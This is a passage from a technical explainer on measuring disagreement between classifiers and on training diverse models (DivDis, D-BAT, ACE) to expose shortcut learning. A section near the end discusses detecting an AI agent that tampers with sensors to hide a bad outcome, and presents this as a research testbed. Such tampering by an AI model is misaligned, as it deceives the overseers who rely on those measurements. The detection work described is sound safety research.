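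This limitation matters most on shifted data, where a shortcut can make one model much less accurate than another. On the coastal farm, where the cows stand on sand, the animal rule gets every photograph right and the background rule gets three-quarters right. Observed and expected agreement are then both 0.75, so kappa is zero. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is zero whenever exactly one of the two models makes no errors. If neither makes any, as on held-out data under complete correlation, kappa is zero divided by zero. In the farm example, the 25% disagreement rate and the two accuracies reveal the shortcut, while kappa adds nothing. An engineer should report the disagreement rate, both accuracies and kappa together.

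### How many images kappa needs

Researchers have often reported kappa without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. They draw N images at random with replacement from a set of N, keeping the two models' results for each image together, and recompute kappa. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval.

These intervals are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 images. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracy above 90%. High accuracy is a problem because kappa depends on the errors, and accurate models make few. A model with 99% accuracy makes only about ten errors on 1,000 images. With few images and very high accuracy, the estimates are also too low on average, because some resampled sets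 contain no errors by one of the models.

A standard large-sample formula gives confidence intervals for kappa of roughly 0.47 to 0.64 for pair A and −0.04 to 0.09 for pair B. A thousand images are enough to distinguish these pairs, but not to distinguish a kappa of 0.56 from one of 0.50. Running a classifier on 10,000 held-out images takes little compute, so the usual limit is the amount of labelled shifted data, as in the unfamiliar-camera test of the diabetic eye disease models.

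Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with human observers. Each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the order of similar models was uncertain. The reanalysis still supported the broader finding that people's errors were more like one another's than like the models'. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) does report intervals, for 45 vision models that identified objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched the error consistency between the observers. Because the test used only 80 silhouettes, the exact rank of most models is uncertain.

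### Counting which wrong answer a model gave

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both misclassify a photograph, even if one labels a cow on a beach "camel" and the other labels it "horse". Checking whether the wrong labels match is useful for finding shortcuts, since models that rely on the same misleading background should tend to give the same wrong label.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes the wrong answers into account. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and designed it for language models answering multiple-choice questions. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, the observed agreement is

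c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let every question have m options. Then

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

Dividing by m − 1 assumes that models with unrelated errors would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The final step, as for kappa, subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the expected agreement.

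If only the chosen labels are available, an engineer can give each one a probability of one. Suppose pair A had ten classes. The measure would be 0.58 if the two models agreed on the wrong label for each of the 60 images that both got wrong, and 0.26 if they never agreed on it. Error consistency is 0.56 in both cases. With two classes, each image has only one possible wrong label, and Goel and colleagues prove that the two measures are then identical.

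Using probabilities helps when models are nearly undecided. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their chosen labels differ but their outputs are almost the same, and the measure gives them nearly the same score as two completely undecided models. Probabilities can also mislead, because the measure is computed as if each model separately drew its answers at random from its probabilities. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question would score zero against an exact copy of itself. It is therefore sensible to compute the measure from the chosen labels as well.

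The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the other classes can also be wrong. Two models that both mistake one breed of dog for a similar breed will agree more than this assumption predicts, even if neither relies on a shortcut.

### Retraining noise

The agreement between two runs of the same training recipe is usually a better benchmark for kappa than zero, because two models trained on the same data nearly always share some errors. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this agreement for a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network was 90.0% accurate, and they trained 100 copies for each source of randomness.

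Copies that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Varying only the order of the training data gave 10.6%, tiny rounding differences in the software that runs the network gave 10.5%, and varying everything at once gave 10.7%. Summers and Dinneen also changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, and the finished models varied nearly as much as with all the other sources combined. It therefore hardly matters which random choice an engineer varies to measure retraining noise. Fixing the seed may not remove the noise, because the rounding differences don't depend on a seed. An engineer can only switch them off, which slows the software somewhat.

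At 90% accuracy, a disagreement rate of 10.7% implies a kappa of at least 0.41. Pair A has a kappa of 0.56, so it could easily be two runs of the same training recipe. Its disagreement rate is between 8% and 14%, depending on how often the models gave different wrong labels. The models in Pair B disagree on about 18% of their images, well above the noise that Summers and Dinneen found.

### Why disagreement often equals error

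In that experiment the disagreement rate was 10.7%, close to the error rate of 10.0%. This is surprising because two models that each err on 10% of the images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar match across several datasets and network types. In one case, ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images erred on 33.7% of the test images, and pairs with different initial weights disagreed on 30.7%. Earlier work had found the same match for networks trained on separate sets of data, where one might expect more disagreement.

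The rate at which two models disagree does not always match their error rate. McCoy's 100 BERT models each misclassified about 16% of the held-out MNLI pairs, but two of them disagreed, on average, on only 7%. The ResNet-50 models that D'Amour and colleagues tested on ObjectNet misclassified about 74% of the images and disagreed on 51%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the equality by calibration. Suppose an engineer trains many runs and records what share of them labels each image "cow". The runs are calibrated as a group if, among the images that 70% of them call "cow", 70% really are cows, and likewise for every other share and class. With two classes, the proof is short. Take all the images that a share q of the runs call "cow" and the rest call "camel". Two random runs disagree on such an image if one says "cow" and the other "camel", which has probability

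q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

By calibration, a share q of these images are cows, and a random run gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are camels, which a run gets wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. The two match because the correct label is distributed like the answer of another run. When q is 0.7, both rates are 42%. Since they are equal for every q, they are also equal over the whole dataset.

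A shared shortcut violates this condition. If every run labels cows on a beach "camel", q is zero for those images although they all show cows. Disagreement on those images is then zero and error is 100%. McCoy's models came close to this on passive sentences.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, criticise the explanation by showing that the calibration condition is so strong that the equality follows from it almost immediately. They also call its practical use circular. Estimating error from disagreement is attractive because it needs no labels, but checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their paper.

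One could avoid the circle by assuming that calibration carries over from familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even on familiar data, and worse overall on a shifted dataset with the same classes. Calibration was therefore least reliable where an error estimate would be most useful. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration scores did not explain.

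In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) offer an explanation of why disagreement can stay close to error, and it does not assume calibration. They took the main directions of variation in the last layer of 20 networks and matched them across the networks, treating each matched group as one feature. A few features appeared in many images, and most appeared in few. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it, and pairs of networks that shared more features tended to share more errors. They used these patterns to build a simplified mathematical model with common and rare features, in which disagreement stays close to error as long as the two kinds of feature occur in certain proportions.

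Under the model, changing the mix of images could break the equality between error and disagreement. When CIFAR-10 was divided into five groups by how blue the images were and classifiers were trained on each group separately, the gap between error and disagreement reached ten percentage points in one group, compared with five on the full dataset.

Their result suggests why retraining noise may reveal little about a strong shortcut. A background that accompanies nearly every cow in the training data is a common feature, so nearly every run should learn it, and the runs would differ mainly in rarer features. But their method does not label features as spurious or intended, so it does not test this directly.

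### Disagreement without a difference in quality

Runs that disagree on a tenth of the images can still be equally good. Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of such images, varied by only 0.03 points. The runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points. Each run gets a somewhat different set of images wrong, and the number of errors varies by chance.

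Jordan also shows how large this luck should be. If the runs of a two-class recipe are calibrated as a group and their true accuracies barely differ, the variance of their test accuracy is about

error rate / 2n

where n is the number of test images. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. A run that scores 91% may be no better than one that scores 90%, and its higher score is no evidence that it avoided a shortcut.

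BERT-Large, the bigger of the two standard BERT models, is an exception. Jordan fine-tuned both sizes 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation across runs was 0.80 points on the test set but only 0.21 in true accuracy. For BERT-Large, it was 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 in true accuracy, so some runs really were worse than others. A failed run disagrees with the rest and inflates the estimate of retraining noise, so an engineer should check each run's accuracy before including it. Shifted data is the other exception, as the results on sketches showed.

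### Comparing recipes with the baseline

These findings lead to a rule: compare the disagreement between recipes with the disagreement within each recipe, on both held-out and shifted data. For recipes A and B, let D_AB be the average disagreement rate over pairs with one model from each, and let D_AA and D_BB be the averages over pairs from the same recipe. The excess disagreement is

excess = D_AB − (D_AA + D_BB) / 2

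This difference has a simple meaning. For any image, let a_k be the share of recipe A's runs that give label k, and b_k the share of recipe B's. With many runs, the excess on that image is

½ Σ (a_k − b_k)²

The excess disagreement is zero only if each label is equally common in both recipes' runs. Suppose all of recipe A's runs label a cow on a beach "cow", while 20% of recipe B's runs label it "cow" and the rest label it "camel". A run from A and a run from B then disagree 80% of the time, two runs from A never disagree, and two runs from B disagree 32% of the time. The average disagreement within a recipe is 16%, so the excess is 80% − 16% = 64%.

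The baseline has to come from the same data as the comparison. If two training recipes disagreed on half of ObjectNet's images, an ImageNet baseline would make them look very different from each other. But D'Amour and colleagues found that much disagreement on ObjectNet among copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds.

Suppose two recipes have within-recipe disagreement rates of 10% and 12% on held-out data, and a between-recipe rate of 12%. On shifted data, the within-recipe rates are 14% and 16%, and the between-recipe rate is 33%. The excess is one point on held-out data and 18 points on shifted data. With 1,000 images, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about two points, so the held-out excess could be due to chance, but the shifted excess is far too large for that. To get an interval for the excess, an engineer can bootstrap the images, keeping all the models'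 answers to each image together. The interval does not cover the uncertainty from having only a few seeds.

There are four possible outcomes.

| | No clear excess on shifted data | Clear excess on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| **No clear excess on held-out data** | The recipes behave alike. They may share a shortcut, or the shifted data may contain few shortcut-breaking examples. | The recipes probably rely on features that go together in familiar data and separate in the shifted data. This is the clearest sign of a shortcut. |
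| **Clear excess on held-out data** | The recipes have learned different things about familiar inputs, such as particular classes. On the shifted data they may also make the same mistakes. | The recipes differ more generally, perhaps in accuracy or in the subjects they know well. A much larger excess on shifted data makes a shortcut more likely. |

An incomplete correlation between background and animal can also produce a clear excess of disagreement on both the held-out and the shifted data. A recipe that relies on the background and one that relies on the animal already disagree on the held-out photographs that break the correlation, and they will disagree more often if the shifted data contains more of these exceptions.

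Excess disagreement misses a shortcut that divides the runs of both recipes in the same way. If half the runs of each recipe follow the background and half follow the animal, any two runs are as likely to disagree within a recipe as between recipes, and the excess is zero. Disagreement within each recipe would still be very high on photographs of cows on sand, so an engineer should also check the within-recipe rates, and look at individual pairs as well as averages. If one recipe's runs agree on held-out data but split into two camps on shifted data, as McCoy's did on swapped sentences, an engineer can suspect a shortcut without a second recipe.

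## Training models to disagree

Comparing models can't reveal a shortcut that all of them follow, and training more models from different seeds rarely helps. An engineer can instead change the training objective so that it rewards the models both for fitting the labelled data and for disagreeing on a set of unlabelled, shifted inputs. If those inputs include cows on sand, the objective favours pairing a classifier that relies on the animal with one that relies on the background, because two background classifiers would give these images the same label.

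### Why separate models learn the same feature

Simplicity bias is networks' tendency to settle on the simplest feature that works. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of it for a simplified task. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNets on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, and all 100 relied on colour. Every network trained on one set of face photographs relied on ethnicity, and every network trained on another relied on pale skin, although age or face shape would have worked as well.

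A network that relies on one such feature can do little better than guessing when the correlation breaks. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training, then tested networks on digits in random colours. An ordinary network got 12.3% of them right, where guessing would give 10%. They also joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image predicted the label. Once the digit no longer matched the vehicle, an ordinary network scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about vehicles.

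### Asking which concept was meant

A well-known and probably untrue story tells of a neural network that was trained to find tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to recognise sunny weather. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on AI alignment, treats the story as a failure to ask the user which concept they meant. A person might ask this after noticing that the labels fit several concepts (tanks, sunshine, bright pictures).

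Many systems that request labels instead ask about borderline cases. A network that has already learned to classify by brightness might request labels for images of medium brightness. The user would see no tank in them and answer "no" each time, and the network would learn a more exact brightness threshold. To discover the ambiguity, the network has to find a second concept that also fits the labels. One approach in the Arbital article is to block the learned concept and train again, to see whether the algorithm can learn a substantially different one.

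Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI developed this idea under the name concept extrapolation. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story with real images. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests, and it sorted new images badly when brightness no longer matched the label. Their algorithm then used these unlabelled images to find a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. This classifier sorted the new images correctly. To show a person how the two classifiers differed, they picked the images on which the classifiers disagreed most, and two images were enough to make the difference clear. They published the demonstration without accuracy figures or a description of the algorithm.

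Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later published such an algorithm and a formal definition in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). The task is to produce a classifier that follows the intended concept on data from a new source, using labelled examples from the training source and only unlabelled ones from the new source. Since the labels fit several concepts equally well, an algorithm finds a classifier for each candidate concept, and a person chooses between them using a few extra labels.

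Most methods for finding the candidates minimise a loss of the form

Σ L(h_i) + α Σ A(h_i, h_j)

Here L(h_i) is the error of model h_i on the labelled data, A(h_i, h_j) measures how much models h_i and h_j agree on the unlabelled data, and α is the weight on agreement. The methods differ mainly in how they define A.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

The simplest choice for A, the share of inputs that both models label the same, would give a background classifier and its exact opposite a perfect score for disagreement, although both use only the background. Anyone who knows the first model's label can work out the second's without seeing the picture.

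Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about another by mutual information. For two models it is

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the share of inputs that the first model labels a and the second labels b, p(a) and p(b) are the shares that each model gives those labels overall, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. If both models label half the inputs "cow" and always agree, I is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If they always disagree, I is again 0.69. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent, which for balanced labels means that the models disagree on exactly half the inputs.

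### DivDis: independent heads

Lee and colleagues based their method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), on this measure. DivDis trains a single network with several heads, which are output layers that share the rest of the network. Each training step uses one batch of labelled examples and one batch of unlabelled inputs from the shifted data.

1. The network labels the labelled batch with every head, and the loss penalises each head for its errors.
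2. It labels the unlabelled batch with every head. For each pair of heads, the algorithm counts how often each combination of labels occurs, using the heads' probabilities, and computes the mutual information. The loss penalises any amount above zero.
3. The loss also penalises a head whose overall mix of labels on the unlabelled batch is far from an expected mix, such as the one in the training data. Otherwise a head could become independent of the others by labelling every unlabelled photograph "cow".
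4. The algorithm adds the three parts with chosen weights and adjusts the whole network, including the shared layers.

A training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, mainly because the network processes two batches. The heads learn much the same function at first and diverge later. In Lee and colleagues' toy problem with two input features, two heads started with similar rules and ended up relying on entirely different features, while both still fitted the labelled points.

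### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT (diversity by disagreement training), trains complete models one after another. It trains the first model normally, and that model usually learns the simplest feature. D-BAT then freezes the first model and trains a second to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. This comes close to Arbital's suggestion of blocking one concept and learning another. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once but found it unstable.

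For a task with two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

−ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its label at random from its probabilities. Suppose the first model gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 for a cow on sand. If the second does the same, the chance of disagreement is 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If the second gives "cow" 0.95, the chance is 0.905 and the penalty drops to 0.10. With more than two classes, the method groups them into the label that one model chose and all the others.

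The penalty comes from a worst-case argument. It holds if the network can represent a model that is correct on both the training data and the shifted data. We don't know which model that is, but it must be one of those that fit the training data, so the first model's error on the shifted data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any of them. Training the second model is an attempt to find that largest disagreement, so the disagreement it reaches is an estimate of how wrong the first model might be.

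Pagliardini and colleagues also analyse a simplified case where colour and shape predict the label equally well. They prove that if the first model uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled data in which colour and shape occur in new combinations.

Unlike DivDis, D-BAT does not penalise the second model for predicting the exact opposite of the first. The second model can't simply reverse the first because it must also fit the labelled data, where the reversed answers would be wrong.

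### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

Daniels and colleagues' ACE algorithm requires disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. The engineer chooses a lower bound on how often the candidate features conflict, and the algorithm uses that bound to select inputs. With two heads and two classes, each step works as follows.

1. For every unlabelled input in the batch, the algorithm multiplies the heads' probabilities to find how likely the first head is to say "cow" and the second "camel", and how likely the reverse is.
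2. It ranks the inputs by each of these two numbers and selects the top few from each ranking. With 64 inputs and a lower bound of 0.1, split evenly between the two directions, it selects three per direction.
3. It treats the disagreement on the selected inputs as if it were correct, and trains each head to give its own side of it with more confidence.
4. It applies no disagreement penalty to the other inputs.

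The method enlarges small differences that already exist between the heads. The algorithm selects almost no inputs at the start of training and gradually raises the number to the chosen bound. Requiring confident answers also pushes the boundary between the classes away from dense clusters of inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favour features that people would recognise, because they assume that such features divide the data into clusters.

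### The mix rate

Each loss's performance depends on the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidate features predict different labels. If 10% of the photographs in a collection show cows on sand or camels on grass, the mix rate is 0.1. A perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier would disagree on that 10%. A good loss should give this pair the lowest possible penalty.

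DivDis does so only at one mix rate. Suppose each feature points to "cow" for half the photographs, and the conflicts divide evenly between cows on sand and camels on grass. At a mix rate of r, the two correct heads both say "cow" on a share (1 − r)/2 of the photographs and both say "camel" on an equal share. Each kind of disagreement has a share of r/2. Putting these into the formula for mutual information gives

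I = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

At a mix rate of 0.5, the last two terms add up to −0.69 and I is zero. At 0.1, they add up to −0.33, so I is about 0.37 nats and DivDis penalises the right answer. To remove the penalty while keeping their labels balanced, the heads would have to disagree on half the photographs. The features conflict on only a tenth, so on at least 40% of the photographs, one head or the other would have to depart from its feature. Many of those photographs look like training examples, so fitting the labelled data works against this, and the outcome depends on the weights in the loss.

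The ideal mix rate for DivDis depends on how balanced the labels are. If each feature points to "cow" in 90% of the photographs, the ideal rate is 18%, because two independent heads would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them. D-BAT's penalty reaches zero only if the models disagree on every input, so its ideal mix rate is always 100%. ACE does not penalize the correct pair as long as its lower bound does not exceed the true mix rate in either direction.

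The table gives the penalty for two correct, balanced heads. For D-BAT and ACE, it shows the share of unlabelled inputs on which the loss wrongly pushes the heads to disagree.

| Mix rate | DivDis (nats) | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.37 | 90% | none | 40% |
| **0.25** | 0.13 | 75% | none | 25% |
| **0.5** | 0 | 50% | none | none |
| **0.75** | 0.13 | 25% | none | none |
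| **1** | 0.69 | none | none | none |

Training may not find the right pair even if that pair has a penalty of zero. Ordinary training, which has no disagreement term, also gives no penalty to the right pair or to any other pair that fits the labels. A low bound makes ACE safer but provides less training signal, because ACE then trains the heads to disagree on only a few inputs.

Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets with complete correlations, varying the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. They scored the heads on both the intended and the spurious feature to check whether each method had separated them. The results largely followed the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1 but did worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound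 of 0.5, it led at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already found the same pattern for the two older methods in an independent test, reported in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They joined digits to pictures of cars and trucks and varied how often the two conflicted in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when they always conflicted, and DivDis when they conflicted half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither changing the weight of the disagreement term nor adding models made up for the loss. In a simpler example with linear classifiers, they proved that D-BAT's second model is the exact opposite of the shortcut when the features conflict half the time.

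### Comparison with plain ensembles

The clearest evidence that disagreement training can find what ordinary training misses comes from a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pictured against land or water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every training image whose bird and background did not match. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately.

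| Method (two heads or models) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Plain ensemble** | 34.8% |
| **Plain ensemble, choosing the better model with labels** | 36.0% |
| **Earlier method that diversifies gradients** | 33.4% |
| **DivDis** | 82.4% |

Choosing the better of two ordinary models hardly helped, because both relied on the background. The extra labels were useful only once training had produced a head that relied less on the background. The gradient method tries to make models respond to different aspects of the training images but does not use unlabelled shifted data. Its failure suggests that the shifted images were important, although one comparison can't rule out other differences between the methods as the cause.

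D-BAT produced similarly large gains on artificial shortcuts. On digits in random colours, the better of its two models scored 90.2%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training. On digits joined to vehicles, it scored 73.3%, compared with 50.0%. The unlabelled data does not have to show the same classes, but using the same classes may help. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, accuracy on the vehicles fell to 58.0%.

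The gains on natural data vary more. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a hospital not included in training. D-BAT raised accuracy on it from 80.3% to 93.1%, and DivDis reached 90.4% in Lee and colleagues' own test. Neither Camelyon17 result shows that the models had used a shortcut, because networks can fail at a new hospital for many reasons. On Office-Home, which has photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of everyday object, a single D-BAT model scored 51.1% and an ordinary one 50.4%, a difference within the noise.

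Plain ensembles do better when no single shortcut dominates. Shamsi and colleagues adapted several copies of a model to unlabelled, corrupted photographs. For one type of network, combining the copies was about two percentage points more accurate than the best single-model method. Copies that were adapted separately tended to change in the same way, and adding a term that kept them different produced further gains. The most effective version penalised copies whose losses were sensitive to the same changes in the image.

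### Choosing a head with a few labels

Disagreement training produces candidate heads but does not show which one is right. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how far the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right about each input they disagree on, so every such label helps to choose between them.

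If one head is clearly better, an engineer needs very few labels to identify it. Suppose the better head is right on 90% of the inputs where the heads disagree. Choosing the head that matches a single label from those inputs then finds the better one 90% of the time, and going by the majority of three labels finds it 97% of the time. Labelling random inputs is less efficient because the heads agree on many of them. At a mix rate of 0.1, an engineer would need to label about ten random inputs to get one on which two correct heads differ.

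In the test with digits and vehicles, one well-chosen label was enough to find the better head, though Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default. With four labelled examples from the shifted data, DivDis outperformed two methods that trained directly on 128 such examples. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it also used a large set of unlabelled shifted images and the other two methods did not.

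Settings such as the weight of the disagreement term are also hard to choose. Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy on labelled data from the training source is a good enough guide. Their evidence comes from the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where some training images break the correlation. Daniels and colleagues object that accuracy fails as a guide under complete correlation, because a classifier that uses only the background is then perfect on data from the training source. In their tests, a DivDis model's loss on such data was roughly unrelated to its error on shifted data. For ACE, they instead used the total loss on held-out data, including the disagreement term. This total loss tracked the true error almost perfectly and required no labels from the shifted data.

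### Detecting measurement tampering

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem from AI safety. Several sensors measure whether a task went well, but an AI agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad result. A classifier trained only on cases without tampering cannot distinguish a good outcome from sensor readings that indicate one, because the two always match in its training data. If it relies on the readings as a shortcut, it will miss every successful act of tampering.

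The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can conflict only when the sensors indicate success but the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained one head to predict "good" and the other "bad" on the inputs where the two were most likely to disagree. They knew in advance that the head trained to predict "bad" should follow the true outcome, so they needed no labels to choose between the heads.

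The tests used two datasets and small language models, with up to about a billion parameters. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a real success above a faked one. The best method on both datasets was designed for this problem and scored 0.985 and 0.961. It learns to detect tampering from cases in which the sensors contradict one another, which may happen when an attempt at tampering only partly succeeds. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on the first dataset, did much better than the simpler methods on the second, and beat DivDis on both.

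ACE did not use the individual sensor readings from the untrusted cases. It could therefore be more useful against an agent that never produces contradictory readings, but neither dataset included such an agent. When sensors do contradict one another, the specialised method is the better choice.

### A test for harmful shift

Models trained to disagree can also show whether new data has moved outside the range where a classifier's training determines its answers. In the thesis *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) trains "constrained disagreement classifiers", which agree with an existing classifier on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on a small set of new inputs. If the new inputs resemble the training data, it should be hard to label them differently without changing the answers on the training data.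 If they don't, many labellings are possible and the disagreement rises.

The training objective creates disagreement, so the amount of disagreement means little without a baseline. Ginsberg's Detectron test obtains a baseline in four steps.

1. Take 50 unseen inputs from the original source and train an ensemble of five classifiers to disagree on them.
2. Repeat this 100 times with different inputs and seeds, and record how many inputs the classifiers disagree on.
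3. Set a threshold that 95% of these runs stay below.
4. Train in exactly the same way on 50 new inputs, and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

The test is designed to have a false alarm rate of about 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and ordinary classifiers do somewhat worse on it. The test detected this mild shift in 83% of trials with 50 photographs. It can also avoid flagging changes that don't affect the classifier, such as blacking out the corners of handwritten digits when the network doesn't use the corners.

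A large network trained for too many steps can learn to disagree on every input, so the test no longer distinguishes new inputs from familiar ones. In Ginsberg's experiment, ten training batches were enough for near-perfect detection, and the gap in disagreement between new and familiar photographs was widest at around 50 batches. The choice of model also matters, because linear classifiers may be unable to disagree about inputs far from the training data, while very flexible ones can disagree about inputs close to it.

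An alarm shows that the training data does not determine the new labels, but not whether the original classifier relied on a shortcut. The same baseline, disagreement on held-out familiar data, would also be useful for DivDis, D-BAT and ACE. The earlier comparison with retraining noise does not work for these methods because they are designed to produce models that disagree more than ordinary retrained models. If two D-BAT models disagree on 30% of new photographs, an engineer can train another pair to disagree on held-out photographs from the familiar data and compare that pair's disagreement rate with the 30%.

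### Ensembles that follow the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), working with researchers at Anthropic, tested whether variety without disagreement training is enough. Their paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, is about getting accurate judgements from a language model on tasks that people can't label reliably. Many methods for this train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones without labels. The probe may instead find another feature that is more prominent than truth.

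The group hoped that if the most prominent feature was the wrong one, a large ensemble would still include some probes for the right one. They combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions in Llama 3.1's activations or the main directions of variation. One method built a consensus by adding probes one at a time and reversing any that did not agree with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. The other gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy, labelled number-comparison task.

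On LIAR, a collection of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except the ensembles built from the main directions of variation gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a set of online comments, the prompt asked about sexually explicit content, but the ensembles' answers still matched toxicity at least as closely. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, says that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)".

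The result suggests that variety alone is a poor safeguard when one feature is much more prominent than the rest. A consensus rule may even make things worse, because it favours whatever feature most of the probes already reflect. However, the result is not a test of DivDis, which optimises for disagreement on unlabelled data, as these ensembles did not.

### Disagreement on irrelevant features

A badly chosen unlabelled set can add a shortcut that lets a model satisfy a disagreement loss without learning the intended feature. Suppose the labelled photographs come from one camera and the unlabelled ones from another that produces slightly grainier pictures. A second model could label smooth pictures by their background and give grainy ones the opposite of the label their background suggests. It would fit the training data perfectly and disagree with a background classifier on every unlabelled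 photograph, without using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two sets of data apart is easier than learning a new feature.

DivDis would penalise this pair, because the answers are exact opposites on the unlabelled data. But a head could become independent of the first by following the lighting or the camera angle whenever a picture is grainy. Daniels and colleagues report the same weakness in ACE, whose heads may disagree because of unrelated features as long as they remain accurate on the labelled data. They suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of the two datasets. An engineer can reduce the risk by collecting both datasets with the same equipment and in the same places, so that they differ mainly in how features combine.

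Benoit and colleagues give a more general reason why disagreement is not sufficient. A large network can fit the training data and still label the new inputs in almost any way. They prove that one can choose almost twice as many models as there are new inputs, with every pair agreeing on at most half of those inputs, and still have no model that does better than guessing. The methods work in practice because networks are biased towards simple features, which is also the cause of the original problem. The second model therefore tends to learn another fairly simple feature instead of an arbitrary set of labels.

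The choice of network therefore matters. Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best and second-best combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds with a complete correlation and on Office-Home. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do best. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.1% for D-BAT and 49.4% for DivDis, well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues report for DivDis. Training five models instead of two did not close the gap.

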